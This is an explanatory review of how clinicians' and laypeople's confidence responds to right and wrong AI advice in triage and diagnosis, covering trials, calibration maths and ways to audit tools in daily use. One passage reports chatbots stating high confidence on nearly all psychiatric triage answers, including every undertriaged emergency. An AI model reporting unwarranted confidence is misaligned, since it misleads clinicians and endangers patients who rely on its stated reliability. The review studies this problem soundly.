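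The 22 endoscopists watched 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes and can become cancerous. For each video, they decided whether it showed cancer or its early signs and rated their confidence from 0 to 9, once with an AI and once without. They were specialists studying detailed recordings, so their task was less like triage than the GPs' choice of referral.

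| Change after seeing the AI | Number of decisions | Confidence without AI | Confidence with AI | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From wrong to right | 91 | 3.44 | 4.23 | 0.79 |
| From right to wrong | 31 | 2.80 | 3.77 | 0.97 |

Confidence rose slightly more for the harmful changes than for the helpful ones. The rise was statistically significant only for the helpful changes (p = 0.028, compared with p = 0.10 for the harmful ones), but this doesn't show that confidence rose only when it should. There were too few harmful changes to rule out chance. The AI was not at fault in 11 of the 31 harmful changes, because the endoscopist abandoned a right answer that the AI supported.

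Final confidence was 0.46 points lower after the harmful changes. As with the GPs, though, the endoscopists were already less sure about these videos before the advice, by 0.64 points.

Users may have had one clue that the AI was unreliable, which was how steadily it marked suspicious areas on the screen. The marking was steady in 82.2% of the successful corrections but only 37.5% of the harmful ones, so an attentive user could have taken a flickering marking as a warning.

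Some endoscopists used the AI first and then watched the videos again without it, which left them less confident but no less accurate. A hospital that judged their need for the AI by their confidence would have overestimated that need.

### Agreement and trust

When the AI was wrong, it led endoscopists to change a right answer to a wrong one in 20 decisions. In another 79, they were already wrong and kept their answer. There were only two possible answers, so the AI must have agreed with them. Such errors are hard to notice because a second opinion supports them.

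People seem to trust an artificial decision-maker more when it agrees with them. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), 263 people with no medical or triage training read about emergencies and chose which of two casualties to treat. They then saw what an artificial decision-maker had chosen in a similar emergency and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the decision-maker's choice matched the participant's own (p = 0.02).

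That ratio is for participants who could click a button to read an explanation. The ratios for those who always saw an explanation, or never saw one, did not differ significantly. The effect was modest, with correlations between matching choices and trust of only 0.22 and 0.15 in the two groups of volunteers.

The result concerns trust in the decision-maker rather than confidence in a decision. Smith and colleagues also chose dilemmas on which experts disagree, so there was no right answer to show whether the extra trust was deserved. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of laypeople diagnosing themselves with a talking AI, raises the concern that agreement may strengthen people's belief in a first diagnosis, whether it is right or wrong.

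### When agreement should make a clinician surer

It is often reasonable to trust a source more because it agrees with you. Suppose a clinician has to decide whether a patient can safely wait. On her own, she is right for 70% of patients, and the tool is right for 80%. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong when the tool is wrong than when it is right.

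They are both right for 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of patients and both wrong for 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. With only two possible answers, they agree in both situations, which makes 62% of patients. When they agree, they are therefore right 56 ÷ 62 = 90% of the time. In general, if the clinician is right with probability p and the tool with probability q:

share right when they agree = (p × q) ÷ [p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)]

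A clinician who was 70% sure should become 90% sure when the tool agrees with her. They disagree on 38 of every 100 patients, and she is right about 14 of those 38, so her confidence should drop to 37% when they disagree. She might still keep her answer if it is the more cautious one.

The calculation treats all patients as equally difficult. Suppose instead that half are easy, with the clinician and the tool each right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with the clinician right 45% of the time and the tool 65%. Hard patients might include those who look well but are seriously ill, which could lead a clinician to do worse than chance. Overall accuracy is still 70% for the clinician and 80% for the tool. The table shows the results for 4,000 patients if errors are independent within each half.

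| Patients | Agree and right | Agree and wrong | Share right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 of equal difficulty | 2,240 | 240 | 90% |
| 2,000 easy | 1,805 | 5 | 99.7% |
| 2,000 hard | 585 | 385 | 60% |
| Easy and hard together | 2,390 | 390 | 86% |

When the clinician and the tool agree, they are now right 86% of the time overall but only 60% of the time for hard patients, who account for 385 of the 390 shared errors. A clinician who reports 90% confidence whenever the tool agrees will be underconfident about the easy patients and overconfident by 30 percentage points about the hard ones.

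Agreement is still some evidence about the hard patients, because it raises the chance that she is right from 45% to 60%. This holds only if the tool is right about more than half of them. If it were right about 40%, she would be right 35% of the time when it agreed with her, so its agreement should make her less sure. A tool with excellent overall accuracy could be this bad for a small group, such as patients whose illness rarely appears in its training data.

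With the five ESI levels, agreement between a clinician and a tool can be stronger evidence than with a two-way choice, because two wrong answers don't have to match. If the clinician is right 70% of the time and the tool 80%, their errors are independent, and their answers match half the time when both are wrong, then the answer they agree on is right 95% of the time. But triage errors tend to go in the same direction, so wrong answers may match more than half the time.

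The calculation also assumes that the clinician decides before she sees the suggestion. If she copies the tool, they agree about every patient and are right 80% of the time, which is no better than the tool alone.

### When people and tools make the same mistakes

These errors can be far from independent. In Roser and colleagues' experiment, endoscopists working alone were right in 73% of the decisions the AI got right, but only 45% of those it got wrong. The endoscopist and the AI initially agreed in 724 of 1,034 decisions and were right in 640 (88%) of those. If their errors had been independent and their overall accuracy the same, they would have been right in 93% of the decisions they agreed on.

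The overlap looks larger in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI's help. The AI showed them a wrong prediction 120 times, and their final diagnosis matched it in 93 of these cases. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had already been wrong without the AI. The pathologists' unaided diagnoses were therefore wrong in at least 81 of the 120 cases where the AI erred (68%), compared with at most 18% of all cases.

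The AI misled the pathologists in the other 12 cases. An experiment that counts only misleading advice would leave out the 81 in which the AI's prediction matched what the pathologists already thought, which could easily have made them more confident.

Clinicians and triage tools have many chances to make the same mistakes. They often work from the same vital signs and main complaint, so both may misjudge a patient who hides his chest pain. If developers trained the tool on triage levels that nurses assigned, it may also have learned the nurses' habits. A hospital can check for shared mistakes in its own records by comparing how often nurses were right when the tool was right and when it was wrong.

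### Two aids for laypeople, and the certainty nobody measured

The evidence so far concerns a single tool that is sometimes wrong, but a hospital choosing between products also wants to know whether people feel less confident with the less accurate one. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a German trial, came close to testing this with laypeople. Each of the 600 participants read one real patient's description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then read advice from either Ada, a symptom-checking app, or the early 2024 version of ChatGPT, and chose again.

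| Aid | Correct before | Correct after | Self-care cases correct before | Self-care cases correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% | 13.1% | 36.9% |
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

In Kopka and colleagues' trial, Ada improved people's decisions and ChatGPT didn't. The researchers recorded accuracy and changes in urgency but not how certain participants felt, so the trial can't show whether people were surer with Ada than with ChatGPT.

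Separate interviews with 24 people did cover certainty. One participant had been fairly sure the symptoms weren't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possible causes first. "These answers have confused me now", the participant said. Others said confusing or contradictory information made them want to see a doctor quickly.

It is unclear which aid would have made people more certain. Ada's advantage came mainly from patients who could safely look after themselves. People who correctly decide to stay at home may still worry, while those who book an unnecessary appointment may feel sure they did the sensible thing. If so, certainty ratings could be higher for the aid that sends too many people to the doctor. This is a guess, but the same could happen with nurses using a tool that overtriages.

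Participants also kept a correct answer fairly often when the tool's advice was wrong, in 21 of 29 cases with Ada and 22 of 36 with ChatGPT. Without certainty ratings, we don't know whether the people who changed their answers were the ones who had doubts.

Gomez, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *How large language model-powered conversational agents influence decision making*, did ask about confidence. They had 49 laypeople judge the urgency of written cases, talk to an assistant based on GPT-4, and judge again. Confidence and accuracy both rose, and people who had been less confident moved further towards the advice. Judging the cases a second time could again explain some of the rise in confidence. The experiment compared a rational and an empathic conversational style, and style made no significant difference to how far people followed the advice. Both styles used the same model, so the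 experiment can't show whether people feel more confident with a more accurate tool.

In the German trial, participants read finished answers instead of typing in the symptoms themselves, which probably made both aids look better than they would at home. Nature Asia (2026) reports that in another randomised study, members of the public often gave language models incomplete or incorrect information about a case.

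### What is missing for triage clinicians

No published experiment appears to have given triage nurses both right and wrong advice and compared their confidence in the two situations, patient by patient. The closest evidence comes from GPs who chose referrals for two misdiagnosed lesions. Evidence from specialists reading images is a poor substitute, because a triage nurse can ask the patient another question or notice that he looks worse than his vital signs suggest. She might therefore be better than an endoscopist at sensing that a tool is wrong, but she also has less time and information, which might make her worse.

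A new experiment should separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of a difficult patient. The GPs all saw wrong advice on the same two lesions, and the endoscopists saw an AI's own mistakes, which tended to fall on difficult videos. Both groups were already less sure about these cases before they saw the advice. Researchers could avoid this problem by showing each past patient's case with right advice to some nurses and with wrong advice to others. If confidence is still lower with the wrong advice, the nurses have noticed something about the advice itself.

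A hospital that counts on its nurses to catch the tool's mistakes needs that distinction, but a charge nurse looking for patients to recheck doesn't, because a low rating is useful to her whatever causes it.

The comparison described earlier, with 40 nurses and 240 wrong recommendations, would be about the right size. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in confidence of about 4 points. If half of the wrong recommendations were undertriages, it could detect a fall of about 5 points on those alone.

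## Ways to make confidence more informative

If nurses are just as confident in a triage tool when it is wrong as when it is right, a hospital can change what the tool displays or how nurses work with it. Researchers have tested several such changes, though rarely at triage. Most of the experiments measured accuracy or trust, not whether people's confidence became a better guide to whether the tool was right.

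Better calibration might also help nurses use the tool. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found that radiologists whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy gained more from AI than equally accurate but less well-calibrated colleagues. The average gain was only half a percentage point, and the study can't show that improving someone's calibration would make AI more useful to them.

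### Showing the tool's own confidence

Many tools calculate how likely each suggestion is to be right. A hospital can display that number so that nurses follow the suggestion when the number is high and use their own judgement when it is low. This works only if the number tends to be higher for right suggestions than for wrong ones.

Suppose a nurse triages 70 of 100 patients correctly, and her accuracy is the same whatever confidence the tool displays. Tool X triages 80 of the 100 correctly and displays 80% confidence for every patient. It is perfectly calibrated, but the display never helps her decide when to override it. Her best policy is to follow the tool every time, which gets 80 patients right.

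Tool Y is also right about 80 of the 100 patients. It displays high confidence for 60 patients and is right about 57 of them. It displays low confidence for the other 40 and is right about 23 of them. If the nurse follows Tool Y for the first group and uses her own judgment for the second, she is right about 57 patients in the first and 28 in the second, for a total of 85.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned this reasoning into a general model. For each person there is a switch point, the level of displayed confidence at which the tool is exactly as likely to be right as she is. Below it she should keep her own answer, and above it she should take the tool's. The model then predicts:

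final accuracy = h × [a × R + (1 − a) × W] + a × (1 − R)

Here h is the person's accuracy alone and a is the tool's. R is the share of the tool's right answers that fall below the switch point, and W is the share of its wrong answers that do. The ideal tool has a low R and a high W. For Tool Y, R is 23/80 and W is 17/20, so final accuracy is 0.7 × (0.23 + 0.17) + 0.57 = 0.85.

A less accurate tool can therefore help a nurse more. If Tool Z got the same 57 patients right with high confidence but only 18 of the other 40, it would be right about 75 in total. The nurse using it would still be right about 85, five more than with Tool X.

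Li and Steyvers tested the model on 110 American adults, who watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and said which of four colours was most common. They rated their confidence, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own. Each person did this 100 times with one of five AIs. The type 2 areas in the table are for the AI's confidence, not the participants'.

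| AI's accuracy | AI's type 2 area | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

When AI accuracy was fixed at 66%, people did better the more informative the AI's confidence was. An AI that was right only 55% of the time helped people more than the three AIs that were 66% accurate but had less informative confidence.

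Counting dots is very different from triage, and the participants, unlike nurses, saw the correct answer after every trial. They could therefore learn how often advice shown with 90% confidence was correct. The model assumes that people already know this. It also assumes that a person does equally well whether or not the tool is sure, which is doubtful for patients who are hard for everyone. If the nurse were right about only 55% of the 40 patients that Tool Y is unsure of, switching to her own judgement for them would give 57 + 22 = 79 correct decisions, one fewer than following the tool every time.

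An early experiment probably ran into this problem. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 laypeople to guess from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. When people could see the AI's confidence, they switched to its answer more often if that confidence was above 80%, so their trust matched its reliability better. But their accuracy didn't improve, apparently because the cases the AI was unsure of were hard for people too.

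### Chatbots that are almost always sure

The confidence a language model states in words may contain almost no information about its accuracy. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave each chatbot 112 invented psychiatric cases and asked it to choose one of four urgency levels and rate its confidence. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. The chatbots chose the intended level about 53% of the time, yet 95.6% of their 1,665 confidence ratings were high. They undertriaged 23 of 415 emergencies and rated their confidence as high in all 23.

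The chatbots made 786 errors, but only about 73 ratings were anything other than high. Even if all of those ratings had been for wrong answers, a nurse who rechecked them would have found about 9% of the errors.

Hiding low-confidence suggestions wouldn't help with chatbots like these, because they almost never report low confidence. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes such a filter, with a cut-off of 6 on a ten-point scale, for a medical model that answers questions about images. The aim is to give clinicians fewer, more reliable suggestions to check.

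A more promising approach is to get the confidence rating from another source. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians to work through six written cases with or without a warning system. Both groups could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberately inserted serious errors in three of the cases. The warning system showed ChatGPT's general score on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average of three language models from other families. Physicians who had it scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark score, and it scored reasoning, not confidence.

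A system can also use disagreement between models to select which answers a clinician has to check. Syfrah, a website that tracks clinical trials, describes a system called SCOUT that compares different models, looks for inconsistent answers from the same model and has the reasoning critiqued. SCOUT passes only the doubtful answers to a physician. *Clinicians need to review only half of LLM outputs* (ESC, 2026), a presentation at a European cardiology congress, reports that checking half the outputs was enough to preserve accuracy in classifying heart disease. Selective checking would save a triage department less time, since a nurse usually has to see every patient anyway.

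### When clinicians absorb the displayed number

Showing clinicians a tool's confidence can also change their behavior in ways that have little to do with whether the tool is right. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 American clinicians, mostly radiologists, classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The AI was right 81% of the time. The clinicians first saw its suggestions alone and later saw them with its probabilities.

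When the displayed confidence was below 90%, clinicians agreed with the AI less (by 0.19 points on a five-point scale) and took about 50% longer to decide, according to the published estimates. The extra time may be useful if clinicians spend it on the images the AI gets wrong. Confidence of 90% or more had no significant effect on agreement, but Rezaeian and colleagues report that it lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.020), which they suspect was due to overreliance.

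That result is doubtful. The same analysis gives a drop of 8.7 points for low displayed confidence, with a p-value of 0.675. A drop almost six times as large is unlikely to be so much less significant, so two of the printed numbers were probably swapped. If the p-values were swapped, the significant drop belongs to the low-confidence images, which may have been harder.

There is better evidence that people take on the tool's confidence as their own. The 270 American laypeople in *As Confidence Aligns* also guessed incomes, first in 40 cases alone, then in 40 with an AI, and then in 40 alone again. They were right 64% of the time without help. The AI was right 80% of the time and displayed an average confidence of 80%. Although participants rated their confidence in their own answer before they saw the AI's, their average confidence moved towards 80% while they worked with it.

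Moving closer to the AI's confidence made calibration worse for most participants. During the AI stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so the shift took their confidence further from their own accuracy. Before the AI stage, more confident people were also slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17). This relationship was no longer detectable during the AI stage or afterwards.

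Some participants also gave a final answer after seeing the AI's answer. Their average confidence was 8 points away from the AI's for their first answers, but only 3 points away for their final answers. If a triage tool displays 80% confidence all day, nurses' confidence ratings may settle near 80% and mostly repeat the display.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also found that people's confidence depended more on the AI's certainty than on whether its advice was right. On a seven-point scale, they were about 0.25 points more confident when the AI was certain than when it wasn't, and about 0.14 points more confident when its advice was correct.

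Exaggerated AI confidence can occasionally be useful. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI's stated confidence was higher than its accuracy justified. This could happen wherever people ignore good advice. The dermatologists, for example, switched to the AI's correct answer only 10% of the time. But nurses who adopted the inflated percentages as their own would become overconfident.

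AI support can improve confidence discrimination, at least for specialists. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), high-confidence readings were 15.5 percentage points more accurate than low-confidence ones without support and 33.3 points more accurate with it. Both figures are averages across 11 radiologists and the AI. In the supported condition, the radiologists had the AI's help and the AI had theirs.

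### Stating who is responsible

A clinician who feels that the AI shares the blame for a mistake may check its advice less carefully. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether it matters what physicians are told about responsibility. They randomly assigned licensed physicians in China to four groups and analysed 24 in each. Every physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national licensing exam, rated their confidence, and then saw advice from GPT-5.2. When they disagreed with the advice, they could revise their diagnosis and confidence rating.

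| What the physicians were told | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% | 15.0 points |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% | 19.3 points |
| Physician and AI developers share responsibility equally | 49.6% | 38.3 points |
| A reminder of responsibility whenever physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 4.0 points |

The reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points compared with no statement (95% interval 4.3 to 20.7) and narrowed the gap. Equal sharing widened the gap by 23 points. It also appeared to reduce accuracy, but that could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

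Liu and Wu define the gap as the absolute difference between confidence and correctness. This is probably each physician's average confidence minus their accuracy, which is the overconfidence gap. It can't be an average over single cases, because physicians would then have to be almost certain whenever they were right and give almost the lowest rating whenever they were wrong. If the gap is the overconfidence gap, mean confidence was about 74% with no statement, 76% with the reminder and 88% with equal sharing. The reminder would then have improved calibration by making physicians more accurate, while barely changing their confidence.

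The researchers also converted ratings on a 1-to-7 scale into percentages, so a gap of 4 points doesn't prove that the physicians were well calibrated, although the groups can still be compared. The experiment didn't report discrimination, so we don't know whether the physicians were less sure when they were wrong.

Physicians who got the reminder and those told that responsibility was shared changed their answers about equally often, but their accuracy differed by 22 points. The groups must have differed in which answers they changed or what they changed them to. This fits Liu and Wu's idea that the reminder makes physicians check a disagreement more carefully, although nobody measured how responsible the physicians felt.

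A reminder like this should add only a few seconds, and only when the nurse and the tool disagree. Liu and Wu reported no decision times, but physicians in the reminder group reported a lower mental workload than those with no statement. Staff might stop noticing the reminder after some weeks. It also doesn't help patients whom the nurse and the tool misjudge in the same way, because it never appears for them.

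### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

If a nurse enters a triage level and a confidence rating before seeing the tool's suggestion, the suggestion can't influence those first ratings. The department can also see whether the suggestion then makes her more or less sure. However, the income experiment showed that even first ratings can drift towards the tool's usual confidence.

The evidence that physicians are more accurate when they analyse a case before seeing the AI's analysis is weak. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 70 American physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who gave their own analysis first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's first scored 85%, compared with 75% for physicians without AI. The 3-point difference could be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the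 final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also found that physicians improved whether they used the AI after reaching their own diagnosis or while working towards it. Those who decided first still sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

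In Everett and colleagues' trial, cases took an average of 688 seconds when physicians went first and 631 when the AI did. The 57-second difference wasn't statistically significant, but it grew to a significant 92 seconds when the researchers excluded physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. A triage nurse would enter only a level and a percentage, which takes much less time than a written analysis.

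In the trial, the system received the physician's answers before it produced its own, which is an easy design mistake to make. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first. Physicians could easily have taken this agreement for independent confirmation. A triage tool should therefore calculate its suggestion without access to the nurse's answer.

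Answering first also gives the nurse's initial confidence more influence. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds that a student would adopt conflicting AI advice by 42%. This influence is useful if people are surest when they are right, but otherwise it makes the errors they feel sure about the hardest to correct.

None of these studies reported whether deciding first improved calibration or discrimination. For now, the best reason to ask for the nurse's judgement first is that it makes her confidence easier to interpret.

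### Telling staff what happened to their patients

Nurses can't learn how often they are right when they feel 90% sure unless someone tells them. In *As Confidence Aligns*, half the participants saw whether they were right after every decision. Their confidence still moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, but less than the other group's did. After the AI was removed, their confidence no longer differed significantly from where it had started, while the change persisted in the group without feedback. Participants' own accuracy stayed about the same throughout the experiment.

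Triage staff seldom get such feedback. In *Structural empowerment of triage nurses in the redirection of low-acuity patients*, a Swiss study, a nurse with three months' experience said, "we don't get any feedback". Paramedics also rarely learn whether their diagnoses were right, according to *Exploring paramedic perceptions of feedback using a phenomenological approach*.

*A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* describes American emergency staff who kept handwritten lists of patients so that they could look up the records themselves later. Even in an organised UK scheme that *Feedback for Emergency Ambulance Staff* examined, feedback arrived one to six months after the event, and the person running the scheme worried that this was too late to be useful.

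The emergency staff also said the feedback they did get was mostly about bad outcomes. A triage nurse in that position would hear about some of her undertriaged patients and almost none of her overtriaged ones. She might respond by rating everyone as more urgent, without her confidence becoming any more informative.

Feedback on confidence has to include the decisions that turned out well. A department could tell a nurse, "You said 90% for 40 patients last month, and reviewers agreed with you on 29 of them." That is 73%, but the margin of error is about 14 points, so it would be better to use a few months of decisions. This feedback takes reviewers a long time to produce. It would be quicker to set up practice on written cases of past patients whose correct triage levels a panel has already agreed on. The nurse could work through thirty cases in about an hour and see each answer immediately.

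No experiment seems to have shown that either kind of feedback makes triage nurses' confidence more informative. *Trust Calibration and Patient Decision in AI-Supported Infectious Disease Triage* (Yang and Malliaris, 2026) describes an experiment in which people accept or reject an AI's triage recommendations after clearer or vaguer feedback, but its published summary contains no results.

### Intervals and updated estimates

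A tool can also show how precise its estimate is. Suppose a department places patients in level 2 if their risk of critical illness is at least 10%. A display of "12%" suggests that the patient belongs in level 2, but "12%, probably between 4% and 30%" shows the nurse that the risk could be on either side of the threshold and that she should look for more information.

Displaying an AI's uncertainty may make staff too cautious, even when its advice is correct. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, a randomised trial, pharmacists in an online simulation checked whether medicines had been filled correctly. They were more likely to reject a correctly filled medicine when an AI that displayed its uncertainty had advised accepting it than when they used an ordinary AI or no AI. However, pharmacists using the ordinary AI relied too much on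 its incorrect advice. In triage, the extra caution caused by displaying uncertainty would probably lead to more overtriage.

Another option is to combine the tool's evidence with the clinician's own estimate using Bayes' rule:

updated odds = clinician's odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the tool's result is among patients who have the condition than among those who don't. Suppose one clinician thinks a patient with chest pain has a 20% chance of a heart attack, another says 5%, and the tool's result has a likelihood ratio of 4. The first clinician's odds rise from 0.25 to 1, which is a 50% chance. The second clinician's estimate rises to 17%. With an ordinary display, both would see the same percentage and have to work out for themselves how much to revise their estimates.

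A trial at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) is designed to test both ideas. According to UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, about 100 doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners will each review eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness. They will estimate the probability of each of five diagnoses from the patient's history, see an AI's output, and estimate again. The output will be either a standard probability or an updated one, with or without a 95% interval, and it will be deliberately misleading in half the cases.

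Clinicians in the trial will give percentages before and after seeing the advice, so the researchers could calculate calibration and discrimination as well as accuracy, separately for accurate and misleading output. No results had appeared by early December 2026. Tundra Space's *Integrating AI Predictions With Clinician Expertise*, a copy of the registry entry last updated in March, lists the trial as not yet recruiting, with completion planned for December. Estimating five probabilities twice would take too long at a triage desk, but a nurse might manage a single estimate of whether the patient can safely wait.

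Updating would also be risky at triage because the nurse and the tool often use the same facts. If she raises her estimate to 20% because of a fast heart rate, and the tool's likelihood ratio of 4 comes largely from the same heart rate, combining the two counts the heart rate twice. The UCSF trial reduces this risk by basing the first estimate on the history alone. A triage department could similarly ask the nurse for her estimate before she takes the vital signs, and have the tool base its likelihood ratio only on what the vital signs add.

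## Checking a tool in daily use

Once a department uses an AI triage tool on real patients, it can't deliberately introduce errors. It also never learns what happened to many of the people it sends home, because its records contain only the tool's suggestion, the nurse's final level and any treatment that followed at the same hospital. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* describes an American study in which 53% of the patients whom a COVID-19 self-triage tool classed as emergencies made no emergency visit in the next 48 hours. Some may not have needed emergency care, while others may have ignored the advice. None of the four real-world studies in the review assessed adverse events or followed patients over the long term.

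### Three emergency departments before and after

The most relevant evaluation of a tool in daily use is *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025). It covers 174,648 visits to the same three departments as the economic analysis by Levin and colleagues, in the same 180 days before and after they adopted the risk model.

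*What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article about the study, reports that nurses using the tool recognised more of the patients who later died in hospital or needed intensive care. They did so even though the share of patients they rated as urgency level 1 or 2 fell from 27.3% to 24.9%, and the share rated level 3 from 48.8% to 39.7%. This suggests that they became better at telling patients apart, although judging them by the outcomes the tool predicts favours the tool.

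The median stay in the departments also fell, from 311 to 292 minutes. Taylor and colleagues attribute about 16 minutes of that drop to the tool after adjusting for other differences. The most urgent patients waited over two hours less for critical care.

Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Those who often agreed generally did better than the tool alone, and those who seldom agreed always did worse. A nurse who accepted every suggestion would do exactly as well as the tool, so the high-agreement nurses' overrides must generally have improved the results on balance, and the low-agreement nurses' overrides must have worsened them.

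Taylor and colleagues point out that the high-agreement nurses may have been more skilled to begin with. A skilled nurse and an accurate tool will often agree because both are often right, so the difference between the groups doesn't show that nurses should agree with the tool more. A department could investigate this by comparing the same two groups in the months before the tool arrived. If the high-agreement nurses were already ahead by as much, the tool probably didn't create the difference.

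Another weakness of a before-and-after design is that other things change too. The three departments adopted the tool at different times between 19 May 2021 and 4 April 2023, so a single unusual event is unlikely to explain the results at all of them. But comparing the 180 days before a spring launch with the 180 days after it means comparing a winter with a summer. If those two dates are the first and last launches, this applies to at least two of the three departments. The share of patients in levels 4 and 5 rose by half, and season could explain part of that rise but probably not all of it.

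The study also didn't follow patients after they left the emergency department, so it can't show whether their health improved. All three departments belong to one health system, and one author, Jeremiah Hinson, is entitled to royalties from the tool.

### Override rates

The override rate is the share of the tool's suggestions that nurses change. It takes little effort to collect and shows where nurses and the tool disagree. If nurses override 8% of suggestions overall but 30% of those for people over 80 who have fallen, somebody should review those patients' records. Counting upward and downward overrides separately helps, because only a downward override can turn a correct suggestion into an undertriage.

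The override rate doesn't show whether the nurse or the tool was right. In Taylor and colleagues' study, the nurses who seldom overrode the tool made better decisions. But a nurse who accepts every suggestion without reading it also has an override rate of zero. A falling rate could mean that the tool has improved or that nurses have stopped checking its suggestions.

### Interviews and staff surveys

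Interviews can show how staff use a tool's output. For *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, Steerling, Svedberg and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 primary care professionals, mostly doctors and nurses, and 12 patients in two Swedish regions in early 2023. All the participants had used a tool that questions patients in an automated chat, then sends staff a report with the patient's symptoms, urgency and possible diagnoses.

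Some professionals said they read the report mainly out of respect for the patients who had filled it in. If one of these professionals chose the same urgency as the tool, the record would show agreement even though the tool had little influence on the decision. Others worried that the tool could give a false sense of security, for example when a patient had skipped questions or answered them wrongly. They thought clinicians needed long experience and confidence in their own competence to avoid trusting the tool blindly, but they also saw a risk that experienced staff would trust their own habits just as blindly.

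One patient said it was easy to feel that you had to exaggerate your problems to get a place on the priority list. If a patient does exaggerate, the tool might classify the answers correctly and still get the urgency wrong. A doctor who saw a clear, consistent report would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

Steerling and colleagues had no data on whether the tool's suggestions were correct, and local managers chose which professionals the researchers could contact. The interviews are therefore better for finding out what to check than for estimating how often something goes wrong.

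Surveys reach more people but often ask about something other than accuracy. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* reports a 2025 survey of nurses in nine Shanghai emergency departments who had used the same AI triage tool for at least three months. The survey asked whether they intended to use the tool. This is useful to know before a wider launch, but nurses may intend to use a tool because their managers expect it.

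### Incident reports

An incident report can explain one failure in detail. *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*, from England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, describes a patient with a history of skin cancer who used an online form to report a new skin problem. A GP made a non-urgent referral, which was appropriate at the time. When the problem got worse, the patient sent a second form that didn't mention the earlier cancer. Administrative staff assumed the patient was already under follow-up and marked the request as routine. The cancer was more aggressive than the GP had first suspected, and the patient needed complex surgery.

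The local investigator thought the questions on the form and the way the software showed a patient's history had both contributed. No one could have learned this from an override rate. The form may not have been an AI tool, but an AI tool that relies on patients' own accounts could fail in the same way.

The number of such reports is a poor measure of how often harm occurs. HSSIB found few reported incidents involving online consultation tools, yet staff at the practices it visited described harm and near misses that they hadn't always reported. Wessex LMCs' *HSSIB Investigation*, a summary of a later inquiry into referrals, says that safety incidents in general practice still can't be reliably identified from national data. Reports also depend on someone noticing the error, so an undertriaged patient who recovers at home, or dies at another hospital, may never appear in them.

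### A minimum check

A department can learn more from a small random audit than from any of these sources alone. The audit needs a confidence rating, a follow-up, and a comparison of accepted and overridden suggestions.

For a few randomly chosen patients per shift, the software prompts the nurse to estimate, in steps of 10%, the chance that her final triage level is correct. The prompt appears soon after she enters the level, and she doesn't know in advance which patients will be chosen. If she could choose when to answer, she might skip the busiest moments, when errors may be most likely. The software also saves the tool's suggestion and version number. The extra question should be practical. epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) describes a study in which triage nurses at six emergency departments recorded whether they expected patients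 to be admitted, covering 46,912 visits in two months.

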